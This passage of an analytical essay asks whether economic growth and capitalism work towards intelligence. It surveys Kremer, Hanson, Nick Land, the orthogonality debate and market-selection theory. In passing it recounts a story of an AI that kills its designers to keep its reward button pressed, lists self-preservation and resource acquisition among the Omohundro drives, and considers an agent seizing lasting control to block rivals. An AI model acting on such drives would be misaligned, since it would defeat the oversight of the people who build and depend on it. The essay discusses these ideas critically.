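Kremer's estimates broadly agree with this over most of history. Annual population growth was about 0.0003 per cent a million years ago, 0.06 per cent around the year 1, 0.4 per cent in the late eighteenth century and 2 per cent in the 1960s. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in technology and population. This comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the proposed cause.

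Growth also recovered from disasters. World population did not grow in the century of the Mongol invasions and fell in the century of the Black Death, then grew by 0.19 per cent a year in the fifteenth century and 0.25 per cent in the sixteenth. The acceleration later ended without a disaster. The table compares the formula with the figures in Kremer's paper. Its growth columns cover the ten years after each date.

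| Year | Population by formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.69 billion | 1.92% | 1.86% |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion | 2.38% | 1.81% |

Population growth fell below the rate required by the doomsday curve in the 1970s, half a century before the predicted date. The population itself stayed above the curve for longer because it had grown faster than predicted in earlier decades. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the curve in 1994. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, it fell below around 2000. There were a little over eight billion people on the predicted date.

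Kremer's fuller model explains the slowdown. People cannot multiply instantly, so when technology improves quickly, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Even without this decline in fertility, biology would have stopped the curve. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the population could not double faster than every 10 to 20 years without a radical change in fertility, but the formula predicted that the population of November 2025 would double within six months. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed leaving the curve by limiting families to just over two children.

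The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was "cancelled". Technology kept improving, but people no longer used the added wealth to have more children, so the number of inventors grew more slowly. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the feedback loop between wealth and invention by letting people spend money on AI systems that do research.

In Kremer's basic model, the acceleration comes entirely from the number of inventors, who are no cleverer than those who lived a million years before. This makes it difficult to use the record as evidence about intelligence.

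### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) offers an alternative to describing the record as a smooth curve that steepens all the time. It models the world economy as growing at a steady percentage rate for very long periods and occasionally moving to a much faster one. The table shows the version Hanson prefers, as revised in 2000. The first row gives the growth of the largest animal brains, for comparison, and the others give world output.

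| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 145 times |

The model dates industry late because of a parameter that sets how sharply one mode replaces another. Farming replaced hunting sharply because the two competed for land and labour. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied farms with better tools, so the change from farming to industry was very gradual. Output could therefore still take 15 years or more to double when the new mode's own doubling time was 6.3 years. If Hanson is right, the Industrial Revolution was one of several such jumps and was still under way a century after Shalizi's end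 date. None of these jumps led to infinite growth, because p equals 1 within each mode.

Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has more adjustable parameters, and the data are weak. For most of history, DeLong (1998) derived the output figures from population estimates. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson later described the evidence for the animal, foraging and early farming eras as "pretty poor". A contributor to the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a model of the same record, thought that with data this bad, fancy mathematics might give no more insight than a verbal debate.

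Hanson also estimates that if another jump resembled earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But the same reasoning predicts the date poorly. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

Hanson points to science as what distinguished the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Hanson suggests the new mode may have begun when specialists exchanged knowledge in print, whereas earlier knowledge had spread between neighbours as seeds and tools. Hanson calls this evidence weak. Even if the suggestion is correct, it concerns how knowledge spreads, which Luuk's formula keeps separate from intelligence.

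### Are companies and markets already superintelligent?

Other writers think the machine intelligence of the past was the business corporation. Tim Maly's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, published on Quiet Babylon, starts from a familiar story about an AI whose designers press a button to reward it for correct answers. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill them and arrange for the button to be pressed without end. Maly thinks something similar has already happened with corporations. For a long time, firms that maximised profit improved people's lives, because profit was close to what people wanted. Then the firms became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. Maly called these thoughts "hastily thrown together" and said they needed about a million caveats.

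The science-fiction writer Charles Stross made a similar comparison in his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the future!*. He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dated their development to between 1553 and 1844 (quoted in DeLong, 2018). According to Boing Boing's (2017) report of the talk, corporations optimise for one kind of growth above all moral considerations. Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, argued in the same month that technology billionaires who imagine a superintelligent AI that will stop at nothing are picturing their own form of capitalism.

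Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers and will resemble each other in some ways. Facebook's employees, for instance, know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander objects to using the resemblance as an argument against fears about AI, since stars resemble fusion power plants and nobody concludes from this that fusion power plants are impossible. Several readers thought that Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was criticising capitalism and using AI only as a comparison.

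Whoever is right about that, the comparison gives little support to the claim that the economy optimises for intelligence. Maly says the target is profit, Stross says it is growth, and Alexander says it is money. A corporation may be very good at pursuing profit and still have no use for more intelligence than profit requires.

Some people extend the argument from firms to markets. They measure intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services, and conclude that markets are superintelligent because people who trade produce far more than people who do not. They add that markets also improve themselves, since world output grows exponentially. But these conclusions depend largely on the choice of measure, and output can grow without any gain in intelligence.

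One critic of the idea imagines fifteen housecats that live behind walls and trade treats through chutes. Each cat has about 10 trillion synapses, or connections between brain cells, so together they have as many as one human. They could specialise and gain from trade, but they could never learn abstract mathematics, because too little information passes between them. A defender of markets can answer that prices are useful because they carry so little information. A baker needs to know that flour has become more expensive, but doesn't need to know why. But prices coordinate what traders already understand, and to learn mathematics the cats would need a kind of thinking that none of them has.

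In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that a company can far outperform any individual on a task that people can divide into many parts and work on side by side. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Adding people helps much less when a task needs a single train of thought. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would have lost at Go to the world champion, because the rest of the staff could hardly have improved the game of the company's best player. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against a team drawn from the whole world. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so companies are often worse at strategy than their cleverest employee.

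*Are corporations superintelligent* expresses a similar view in Bostrom's terms. Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence, and companies come closest to the collective kind. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations are intelligent because economists routinely describe them as having preferences, and they are powerful at achieving them. It also reports an objection from the AI-risk writer Luke Muehlhauser that organisations are less versatile than humans. That seems too strong for a large company, which can hire experts in almost anything. By the definition used here, such a company is more intelligent than any of its staff in the range of goals it can reach, though not in every kind of thinking.

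An intelligence explosion would require more than that. According to Yudkowsky, companies show little interest in improving how they think. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Companies also could not redesign their employees' brains at any point in the period that Shalizi, Maly and Stross describe.

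### Large AI models as a kind of market

If markets and bureaucracies are not minds, large AI models may not be minds either. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi et al. (2025) group them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. A price summarises a vast number of facts about production, and a government statistic summarises a population. A language model summarises an enormous body of text and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

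Every such summary leaves things out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. Farrell and Shalizi describe the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago, where a few standard grades let buyers purchase wheat without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to raise it to a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Grading helped the market handle information in bulk, but made it harder to tell what each farmer had delivered.

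Farrell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that large models were not agents that form their own picture of the world and their own goals, and that making them bigger would not change this, though they allow that someone might build such an agent. They classify the models as a social technology, which leaves open how capable the models can become. Print was also a social technology, and it helped to bring about the Enlightenment. The narrow claim that incentives push machine capability upward can therefore be true whether a model is a mind or a social technology.

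### Does the past transformation support the broad or the strong claim?

The Industrial Revolution provides almost no support for the strong claim, which requires self-reinforcing growth in intelligence. In the best-documented feedback loop, more people produced more inventions, which in turn supported more people, but this loop weakened as soon as richer families chose to have fewer children. Defenders of the claim can argue that machines will now do the inventing that those additional people would have done, but they need present-day evidence for that. Whether capital itself has a purpose is a philosophical question that historical growth data cannot settle.

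Farrell and Shalizi also give a reason to doubt that a whole society optimises for any single thing. They draw on the political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who found that officials usually settle for what is good enough, because their aims conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the armed forces against those of civilians, and it could not calculate how much one was worth in terms of the other. A system full of such compromises may drift in some direction for a long time without having a target it would return to.

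The broad claim has a little more support. DeLong observes that few people in the richest societies now dig, spin or herd, and that more and more people advance knowledge, teach, and handle complicated symbols. Demand for trained minds evidently rose. But DeLong's list also includes nursing, caring for children and entertaining one another, and societies may have paid for schools and laboratories because they had become rich. Supporting the broad claim would require historical evidence that cleverer people and firms won because they were cleverer. Whether they did depends on how competition works, including whether markets reward accurate beliefs.

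The ability to coordinate demonstrably spread in the nineteenth century. Farrell and Shalizi borrow DeLong's phrase "anthology intelligence" for what people can do when markets, bureaucracies and democracies let them combine their knowledge. This makes the group better at reaching goals, and a society could achieve it without any individual becoming more able. The institutions that connected people may have prospered because they moved grain, collected taxes or won wars.

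## Is intelligence the end that capitalism works towards?

The English philosopher Nick Land has argued at greatest length that capitalism has its own purpose, which is intelligence. Land (2014) told a conference that the subject of his talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, had guided all his interests for twenty years. Teleology concerns ends or purposes, so the title means that capitalism and AI have the same end. Land noticed that the same dispute kept arising over both. Some people wanted safeguards against intelligent machines, others wanted controls on markets, and both groups distrusted a process that organises itself.

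Around 2012 Land turned to neoreaction, an authoritarian far-right movement also known as the Dark Enlightenment. D'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that technology billionaires and far-right thinkers have since taken up his vision of AI. Land's account of capital predates these politics. In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, an article in a Lithuanian philosophy journal, Tuomas (2022) finds capital at the centre of Land's work from 1988 to 2018. The 1988 essay was hostile to capital, but his writing from the early 1990s onwards celebrates it.

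### Capital that grows in order to grow

Land begins with the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people often produce more by taking a roundabout route. Suppose a woman who catches five fish a day by hand stops for ten days to make a net, living on what she has saved. The net lets her catch fifteen a day, so within five days she recovers the 50 fish she gave up. If she then uses the surplus to feed a boatbuilder, the route becomes longer and the catch larger. In his essay *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic, 2014), Land describes the accumulation of capital as this diversion of resources from immediate consumption into better means of production. The economic act of saving and the technical act of making a net are here parts of a single process, which Land calls "techonomic".

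In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land argues that commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop, in which each speeds up the other. Larger markets pay for larger factories, for example, whose cheaper goods then enlarge the markets. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any departure from a set temperature, but in Land's account nothing outside the loop gives it a goal. He writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and that humanity is its "temporary host". Accelerationism, the school of thought he helped to found, takes its name from a 1972 book by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wondered whether revolutionaries should "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it.

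Positive feedback magnifies any change, including a fall, as when withdrawals from a bank frighten other customers into withdrawing their money, so it does not explain why the loop should run upwards. Land also holds that anything able to keep feeding the acceleration of society must be capital by nature. This makes it true by definition that capital accelerates society, so we learn nothing from it about actual economies, in which governments and households also decide where resources go.

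The argument moves from capital to intelligence through what Land calls means-ends reversal. In "Monkey Business", a 2013 blog post, he told a fellow neoreactionary who wanted the economy to serve something beyond itself that in modern societies the tools come to dominate the purposes they once served. A shipping company might start by raising money to build ships and end up building ships to raise money. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), defends the human priorities Land calls "monkey business", taking the ordinary view that people eat to live and want a productive economy because it relieves hunger and gives them more freedom.

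Much of what an economy produces is still for people to consume, which seems to count against Land's view that capitalism works towards intelligence. He answers that consumer goods reflect what capitalism has learned about humans and keep them interested in taking part. If he is right, the share of output that goes to consumption should shrink as machines replace workers, because the process will need fewer people's cooperation. The rival account, that the economy optimises for consumption, gives no reason to expect a lasting fall in that share.

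### Intelligence as the making of order

Land regards IQ as a stand-in for intelligence, measured under artificial conditions. In another post, "What is Intelligence?", he defines intelligence as the local reduction of disorder. An intelligent system arranges part of the world in a way that would almost never arise by chance, using feedback to correct itself. Disorder still increases elsewhere, just as a refrigerator heats the kitchen while cooling its contents.

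Creating order, which is how Land defines intelligence, differs from being able to reach goals across many kinds of situation. A pack of cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 different orders. A machine that sorts a shuffled pack selects one of them, which creates about 226 bits of order (each bit halves the number of possibilities). The machine could sort a million packs a day and still be unable to do anything else. An economy full of warehouses and assembly lines also creates a lot of order, so on Land's definition a rise in output is nearly a rise in intelligence. That makes his conclusion easier to support, but also much weaker than it sounds to someone who thinks of intelligence as a general ability.

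### A means to every end

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that very different goals require some of the same means. A machine built to cure malaria and a machine built to make paperclips would both do better if they stayed switched on, wasted little, acquired resources and found new methods. Writers on AI call self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity the "basic AI drives", or Omohundro drives. They normally treat these as subgoals, which an agent pursues to achieve some other goal.

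Pollack reproduces Land's reply that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues from evolution that nature has only ever produced a final value by enlarging something that began as a means. People enjoy sweet food for its own sake, for example, because their ancestors needed the energy. Intelligence improves every other means, so Land considers it the greatest of the drives and expects it to absorb the rest.

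The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom, who named it, would agree with Land that nearly every intelligent agent has reason to become more intelligent. But intelligence can be useful for every goal without being the final goal, just as drivers need fuel for any trip without fuel being the reason for the trip.

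Evolution is also awkward evidence for Land's view. Selection favoured having descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception and devote their lives to abstract mathematics. Land takes this as a sign that an advanced machine would not keep pursuing paperclips either. He may be right about that, but in humans, means have turned into many different ends, including friendship, music and chess. Pollack accepts that human values may have begun as aids to reproduction, but draws the opposite conclusion to Land's. He reasons that if nature supplies no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own, and his might be to love his neighbour.

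### Gandhi and the pill

Land's post "Will-to-Think" reworks a thought experiment that writers on AI use to show why an intelligent agent would protect its goals. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he opposes killing and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might change his values in ways he cannot understand beforehand. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. If Gandhi refuses it, he must trust his present values more than any understanding that could lead him to revise them. Land thinks this refusal is self-contradictory. He also thinks it cannot last, because people who refuse to think will lose to those who are willing to.

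But Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to disturb his values. He could start with a small dose, or first work out what it would mean for a value to become corrupted. He can also think about the pill without committing to take it.

A defender of Land can answer that small doses may have the same result. After each one, a slightly different Gandhi decides whether to take the next, and a hundred changes that each seemed an improvement could add up to one that the original Gandhi would have rejected. Ordinary reflection can also change people this way. This is a good reason to expect thought to change values, but not to expect thought to become what Gandhi values most, since a more intelligent Gandhi might just oppose violence with better-developed arguments.

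### Jessica Taylor's middle position

Jessica Taylor, a former AI alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that thinking changes values but denies that it leads them all to the same end. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes on a graph, so an agent can become more intelligent without its goals changing. Land instead describes a diagonal, on which intelligence and goals change together. *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) restates this as the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases, and rejects it. Taylor also rejects a strong form of orthogonality stated by Yudkowsky, that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond computing how to reach the goal. Taylor thinks the relationship is oblique, somewhere between orthogonal and diagonal.

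One of Taylor's arguments concerns consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange they prefer. Starting with coffee, they pay to get tea, then juice, then coffee again. They have the same drink and three fewer pennies, and a trader could repeat this indefinitely. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the problem and make its preferences consistent, so some sets of values fit badly with high intelligence. But consistency does not determine what the agent should want. A stamp collector and a paperclip maker can both have consistent preferences that a trader cannot exploit in this way, so Taylor does not expect their goals to converge.

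Another argument is that nobody can cleanly separate an agent's values from its beliefs by watching what it does. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action, a, with the highest value of

Σ P(w) · U(a, w)

Here w runs over the possible states of the world, P is the probability the agent gives to each, and U is how much it values the result of the action in that state. Suppose the agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and gives a value of −1 to carrying an umbrella, −4 to getting soaked and 0 to staying dry without an umbrella. Carrying the umbrella has an average value of −1 and leaving it at home has an average value of −2, so the agent takes it. Another agent thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but its values for outcomes in the rain are half as large. Its averages are −2/3 and −4/3, in the same proportion as before, so it makes the same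 choice, and an observer cannot tell whether an agent fears rain more or expects it more.

Greater intelligence changes beliefs. Taylor argues that if beliefs and values are so hard to tell apart, it is doubtful that every mind contains a distinct set of values that greater intelligence leaves unchanged. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, and an engineer could still design a machine that keeps beliefs and values separate. The argument is stronger against the assumption that humans already have fixed values, which thought only helps them satisfy.

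People also express their values in terms of what they believe exists. Someone who thinks they survive only if they keep the same atoms will have to reconsider what survival means when they learn that physics does not distinguish between identical atoms. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new picture of the world, but says that a good one would change the conclusion.

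Taylor guesses, very roughly, that values lie only about three degrees from Land's diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what question the figure is meant to answer. In a comment on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that Taylor's position is still closer to Yudkowsky's in practice, because it matters a great deal which values a superintelligence ends up with. Values would matter in an economy run by very intelligent machines for the same reason, since the machines could all invest heavily in computing power while working towards different ends.

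### Do the winners show what the system is for?

Land's argument about the pill ends with Pythia, his name for a superintelligent oracle. He argues that because whatever we want leads through Pythia, Pythia is what we really want. The philosopher Reza Negarestani calls this a non sequitur in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). A writer needs oxygen to write, but oxygen isn't the writer's goal. Roundabout production has the same structure. However many nets and boats the woman acquires, she acquires them to catch fish.

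Land can concede this about what people want and still rely on competition. If intelligences that improve themselves outcompete those that don't, the survivors will be those devoted to improvement, whatever anyone preferred at the start. Negarestani replies that a trait can be selected without being selected for, a distinction Sober illustrated with a sorting toy. A claim about selection has to specify which trait the process picks out, by what mechanism, and what would have happened without it. It is a separate question whether markets move wealth towards people with more accurate beliefs, as economists' market selection theorems say they will under certain conditions.

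The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a more careful version of Land's case. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, and argues only that such an agent would tend to lose. The agent would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and resist any improvement to itself that weakened its commitment to paperclips. An agent that valued intelligence directly would not have to do either.

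But valuing intelligence for its own sake is expensive too. Suppose a company can carry out five research projects, one after another, each costing 1 and returning 3, 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. A company that wants profit stops after the third, with a gain of 3.5. A company that wants to be as intelligent as possible completes all five and gains 2.8. Competition favours the company for which intelligence is only a means. The other company might do better if nobody could predict the returns and the later projects occasionally led to something very valuable. The essay makes a similar point when it stresses dangers that nobody can foresee. Which motive competition favours therefore depends on how far ahead companies can predict returns, and that could differ between, say, basic science and retail.

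A commenter on the essay objected that ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings, and that very small, fast-copying programs might likewise defeat a few highly intelligent ones by being numerous and varied. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That may be right about a direct contest, but most competition is not direct, and ants have lived alongside more intelligent animals for millions of years.

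The author admits that an agent with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, might need to win only once, and calls this the crux. If it gained complete control early, it could prevent rivals from appearing, and selection would no longer remove its goal. The author responds that keeping control for ever would be a very difficult intellectual task. The agent would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants, so it would need to keep becoming more intelligent. But becoming more intelligent in order to protect its paperclips would not change the agent's goal.

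Land's argument does not require the economy to have conscious intentions. Neon Vagabond's *Trying to explain teleoplexy and retrocausality* explains Land's word "teleoplexy" as goal-directedness that comes from feedback, without a god or a mind behind it. In a forest, for example, trees compete for light, selection favours tall ones, and the forest grows tall again after being cut down. In the sense of optimisation used here, the forest optimises for height, although nobody intended it to. But a tree gains nothing by growing beyond the point where the extra wood takes more energy than the extra light provides. Similarly, an economy could regain its intelligence after every setback and still stop adding to it once more was no longer profitable.

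### Vincent Lê and the verdict of time

Vincent Lê's *Capitalism as Singularity* introduces a 2023 interview in which he discussed why the technological singularity has already happened. The note's title suggests that the singularity he means is capitalism. Lê also wrote *Unknown Lands*, a book on Land's philosophy. Shalizi also placed the singularity in the past, but denied that its markets and bureaucracies were intelligent in the way people experience intelligence. A reader of Lê's note observed that people make mistakes and record what works, while organisms die or pass on useful genes, and that both processes arrive at good solutions by repetition. The reader therefore wondered why Lê and Land call the result "intelligence" at all.

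Lê has also defended Land's idea that selection is a better test of ideas than argument. According to Negarestani, Lê's essay "Spirit in the Crypt" holds that "only time will tell" which ideas are sound, and that superior intelligences will filter out human illusions better than any exchange of reasons could. This is partly right, since investors can argue for years about a business plan that bankruptcy settles in a month. But Negarestani points out that a price also reflects who has power, what is scarce and how people have designed the market. A drug may sell badly because it is useless or because its patients are poor, and interpreting the outcome still requires reasons.

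Negarestani's deeper complaint is that Land treats whatever wins as deserving to win. This counts against Land's enthusiasm for the process more than his description of it. In "Meditations on Moloch", for example, Scott Alexander accepts much of the description but wants people to stop the process.

The academic critics also question the description. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* (2026), argues that Land turns a historical tendency into an agent, so that capital appears to act by itself and labour, law, class conflict and colonial violence get little attention. Tyler still thinks Land is worth reading because he conveys how it feels when technical systems change faster than people can deliberate. But a system can change that quickly without having an aim, as markets do in a financial panic.

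In Land's stranger passages, a future artificial intelligence reaches back in time to select the path that leads to its creation. "Hyperstition", another of Land's terms, could have a similar effect by less mysterious means. Tyler defines it as an idea that becomes real by helping to bring about the future it anticipates. For example, investors who expect powerful AI may pay for the chips and laboratories that make it possible. But expectations can work this way for almost anything, so this would not show that intelligence is capitalism's final end. Investors who expected railways to transform Britain in the 1840s paid for thousands of miles of track.

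Tuomas uses the climate crisis to challenge Land's vision of a technological singularity. Capital's growth damages the physical conditions it depends on, and Tuomas argues that Land overlooks or ignores this side of acceleration. He also finds Land's reading of Deleuze and Guattari selective, because Land dismissed the warning in their later work that breaking up fixed social arrangements could do harm. The climate objection shows that the process could destroy itself, but a process can work towards an end without reaching it. The objection's strength depends on whether new technology can reduce the damage as fast as growth adds to it.

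Tuomas does not think the theory is entirely fantasy, because automation already moves work from people to machines. In the mid-1990s Land expected artificial intelligence to overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, which looks far more reasonable in 2026 than it did then. This is evidence that he saw where the technology was going, but other forecasters, including Vinge, expected much the same without believing that capitalism had a purpose.

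### Cities that use up talented people

Land's own essay "IQ Shredders" contains evidence against the broad claim that competition selects for intelligence in people as well as machines. It argues that successful cities attract talented people, fill their time with work and leave them with few children. The economy gains from their ability for one generation but leaves fewer talented people in the next. If the newcomers had 1.2 children per woman, when a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, each generation of their descendants would be about 57 per cent as large as the one before, and the third would be less than a fifth of the original number.

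The argument depends on talent being inherited strongly enough for birth rates to matter on this scale, which is disputed. It also leaves out schooling, nutrition and other influences on ability. But if Land's assumptions are right, they weaken his case. In "The Monkey Trap" he describes a similar slowing effect over a longer timescale. Hands that could use tools allowed humans to build a civilisation while they were still fairly stupid. Humans then used its wealth to make life easier, which weakened the selection that had been making them more intelligent. This is negative feedback, which Land associates with thermostats.

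Land considers one solution, which is to convert the human species into robotic capital that increases its own intelligence. He calls this the hard-core capitalist response and expects other reactionaries to dislike it. The strong claim could then survive, since it allows machines to make up for a decline in people. But machines would have to take over research and invention before the supply of talented people ran down, and nothing in Land's account of capital guarantees that they would.

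## Does competition reward the more intelligent?

Even if capital has no purpose of its own, competition could still favour intelligence. The broad claim is that it does, and to pass the direction test, clever people and firms must succeed because they are clever. Economists have debated a similar question since about 1950, when critics objected that managers lacked both the information and the tools to find the most profitable course of action. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes the reply several economists gave, which was that competition drives out firms that behave unprofitably, so the survivors behave as if they had done the calculations. In Milton Friedman's 1953 version, a business prospers and expands when its behaviour happens to fit the rational and informed pursuit of returns, and otherwise tends to lose resources. His argument doesn't depend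 on why the behaviour fits, so a lucky firm can survive as easily as a clever one.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) had already given luck a central place. A firm survives by making a profit, which only requires doing better than its actual competitors, so there would be profits "even in a world of stupid men". Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If suppliers move the petrol to another road, different travellers can start moving again, although nobody has changed course or learned anything.

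Long survival is weak evidence of skill too. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs continued the games, about a dozen would still be going after a thousand years. We therefore can't infer much about a company's management from its surviving a century unless we know how many similar companies started out.

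Alchian thinks business involves more than chance. People copy firms that succeed, and some of them innovate by accident because they copy badly. But copying can spread a successful method without any understanding of why it works. An economy like this could find good methods quickly without its firms becoming any cleverer.

Later work found that even maximising profit may not ensure survival. Blume and Easley report a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm that maximises expected profit for its owners almost surely goes bankrupt in the end. The firm pays out earnings above a certain level as dividends, which caps its reserves, and a run of losses eventually uses them up. A firm that keeps more of its earnings has a chance of surviving forever.

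### Two traders and a coin

Financial markets allow a sharper test, because traders who forecast badly can lose money directly to traders who forecast well. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied "complete" markets, in which people can bet on every possible outcome. They proved that who survives there depends entirely on people's beliefs and their discount factors. A discount factor measures patience. Someone with a factor of 0.95 values consumption in the next period at 95 per cent of the same consumption now. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), the same economists give a formula for the case where every period is like a fresh toss of the same coin. Each trader has a survival index:

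s = ln β − Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, p is the true probability of an outcome, q is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The sum measures the error in the trader's beliefs and is zero if those beliefs are exactly right. In the long run, any trader whose index is below the highest ends up with nothing.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Anna believes that the chance of heads is 0.6 and Ben believes that it is 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. Traders like this divide their stakes in proportion to their beliefs, so Anna puts 60 per cent on heads and Ben puts 50 per cent. Each time the coin lands heads, Anna's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each time it lands tails, the ratio is multiplied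 by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If they are equally patient, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

a round. If they start with equal wealth and 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads, Anna ends up about 7.5 times as rich as Ben. The price of a ticket that pays £1 on heads starts at 55p, the average of their beliefs, and moves towards 60p as Anna's share of the wealth grows.

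In the short run, luck matters much more than being right. A single toss moves the logarithm of the ratio up or down by about 0.2, ten times the average gain from being right. Anna's accumulated advantage takes about a hundred rounds to match the typical effect of chance. If a round is a year, that is longer than most careers or companies last.

If Anna's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.97, Anna reinvests 95 per cent of her wealth each round and Ben reinvests 97 per cent. Her impatience lowers the growth rate of her wealth relative to Ben's by ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.0208 a round, slightly more than the 0.0201 she gains from knowing the odds. Ben's share of the wealth therefore grows towards 100 per cent, though so slowly that Anna's relative wealth takes about a thousand rounds to halve. The price drifts towards 50p, which is wrong, even though Anna knows the odds. Blume and Easley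 (2006) make the general point in *The Market Organism* that prices need not converge to the most accurate beliefs in the market.

A market like this selects for patience as well as accurate beliefs, and a difference of 0.02 in patience can outweigh an error of ten percentage points about the coin. Accurate beliefs also do not have to come from intelligence. Anna would make the same profits whether she worked out the odds from careful observation or had a lucky hunch.

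Traders who learn from experience come closer to what we mean by intelligence. Blume and Easley consider Bayesian traders, who start with several possible theories and shift their confidence between them as evidence arrives. All else equal, the market favours those whose theories include the truth and, among them, those with fewer unknowns to estimate. Suppose one trader assumes that each coin toss is independent, while another also allows for the chance of heads to depend on the previous toss. If the tosses are independent, both traders eventually learn the odds, but the second learns more slowly and loses everything. If they aren't independent, the first trader never finds out, and the second wins. Being ready for many kinds of situation is part of intelligence as defined here, but in this model it helps a trader only when the world is complicated enough to require it.

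### When the accurate trader loses

Anna can profit from Ben's mistake because she can take the other side of his bets. When markets are incomplete, such a bet may not exist. Blume and Easley construct an example in which a realist and an optimist both save by buying the same asset. The realist knows that savings double every period, while the optimist expects them to triple and therefore saves more. The realist's share of their combined wealth falls from half in period 1 to 40 per cent in period 2 and about 2.5 per cent by period 10. The realist has made no mistake, but consumes more and saves less. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived. But nobody can easily bet against the overconfident founder of a private company either, so much of business may be closer to this case than to the coin example.

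Economic growth also weakens the result. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) confirms that inaccurate traders disappear when the economy's resources stay within fixed bounds, but shows that this does not extend to a much broader class of models. In a growing economy, people's preferences affect how much they save when they expect to be richer later, and a strong tendency to save can make up for poor forecasts.

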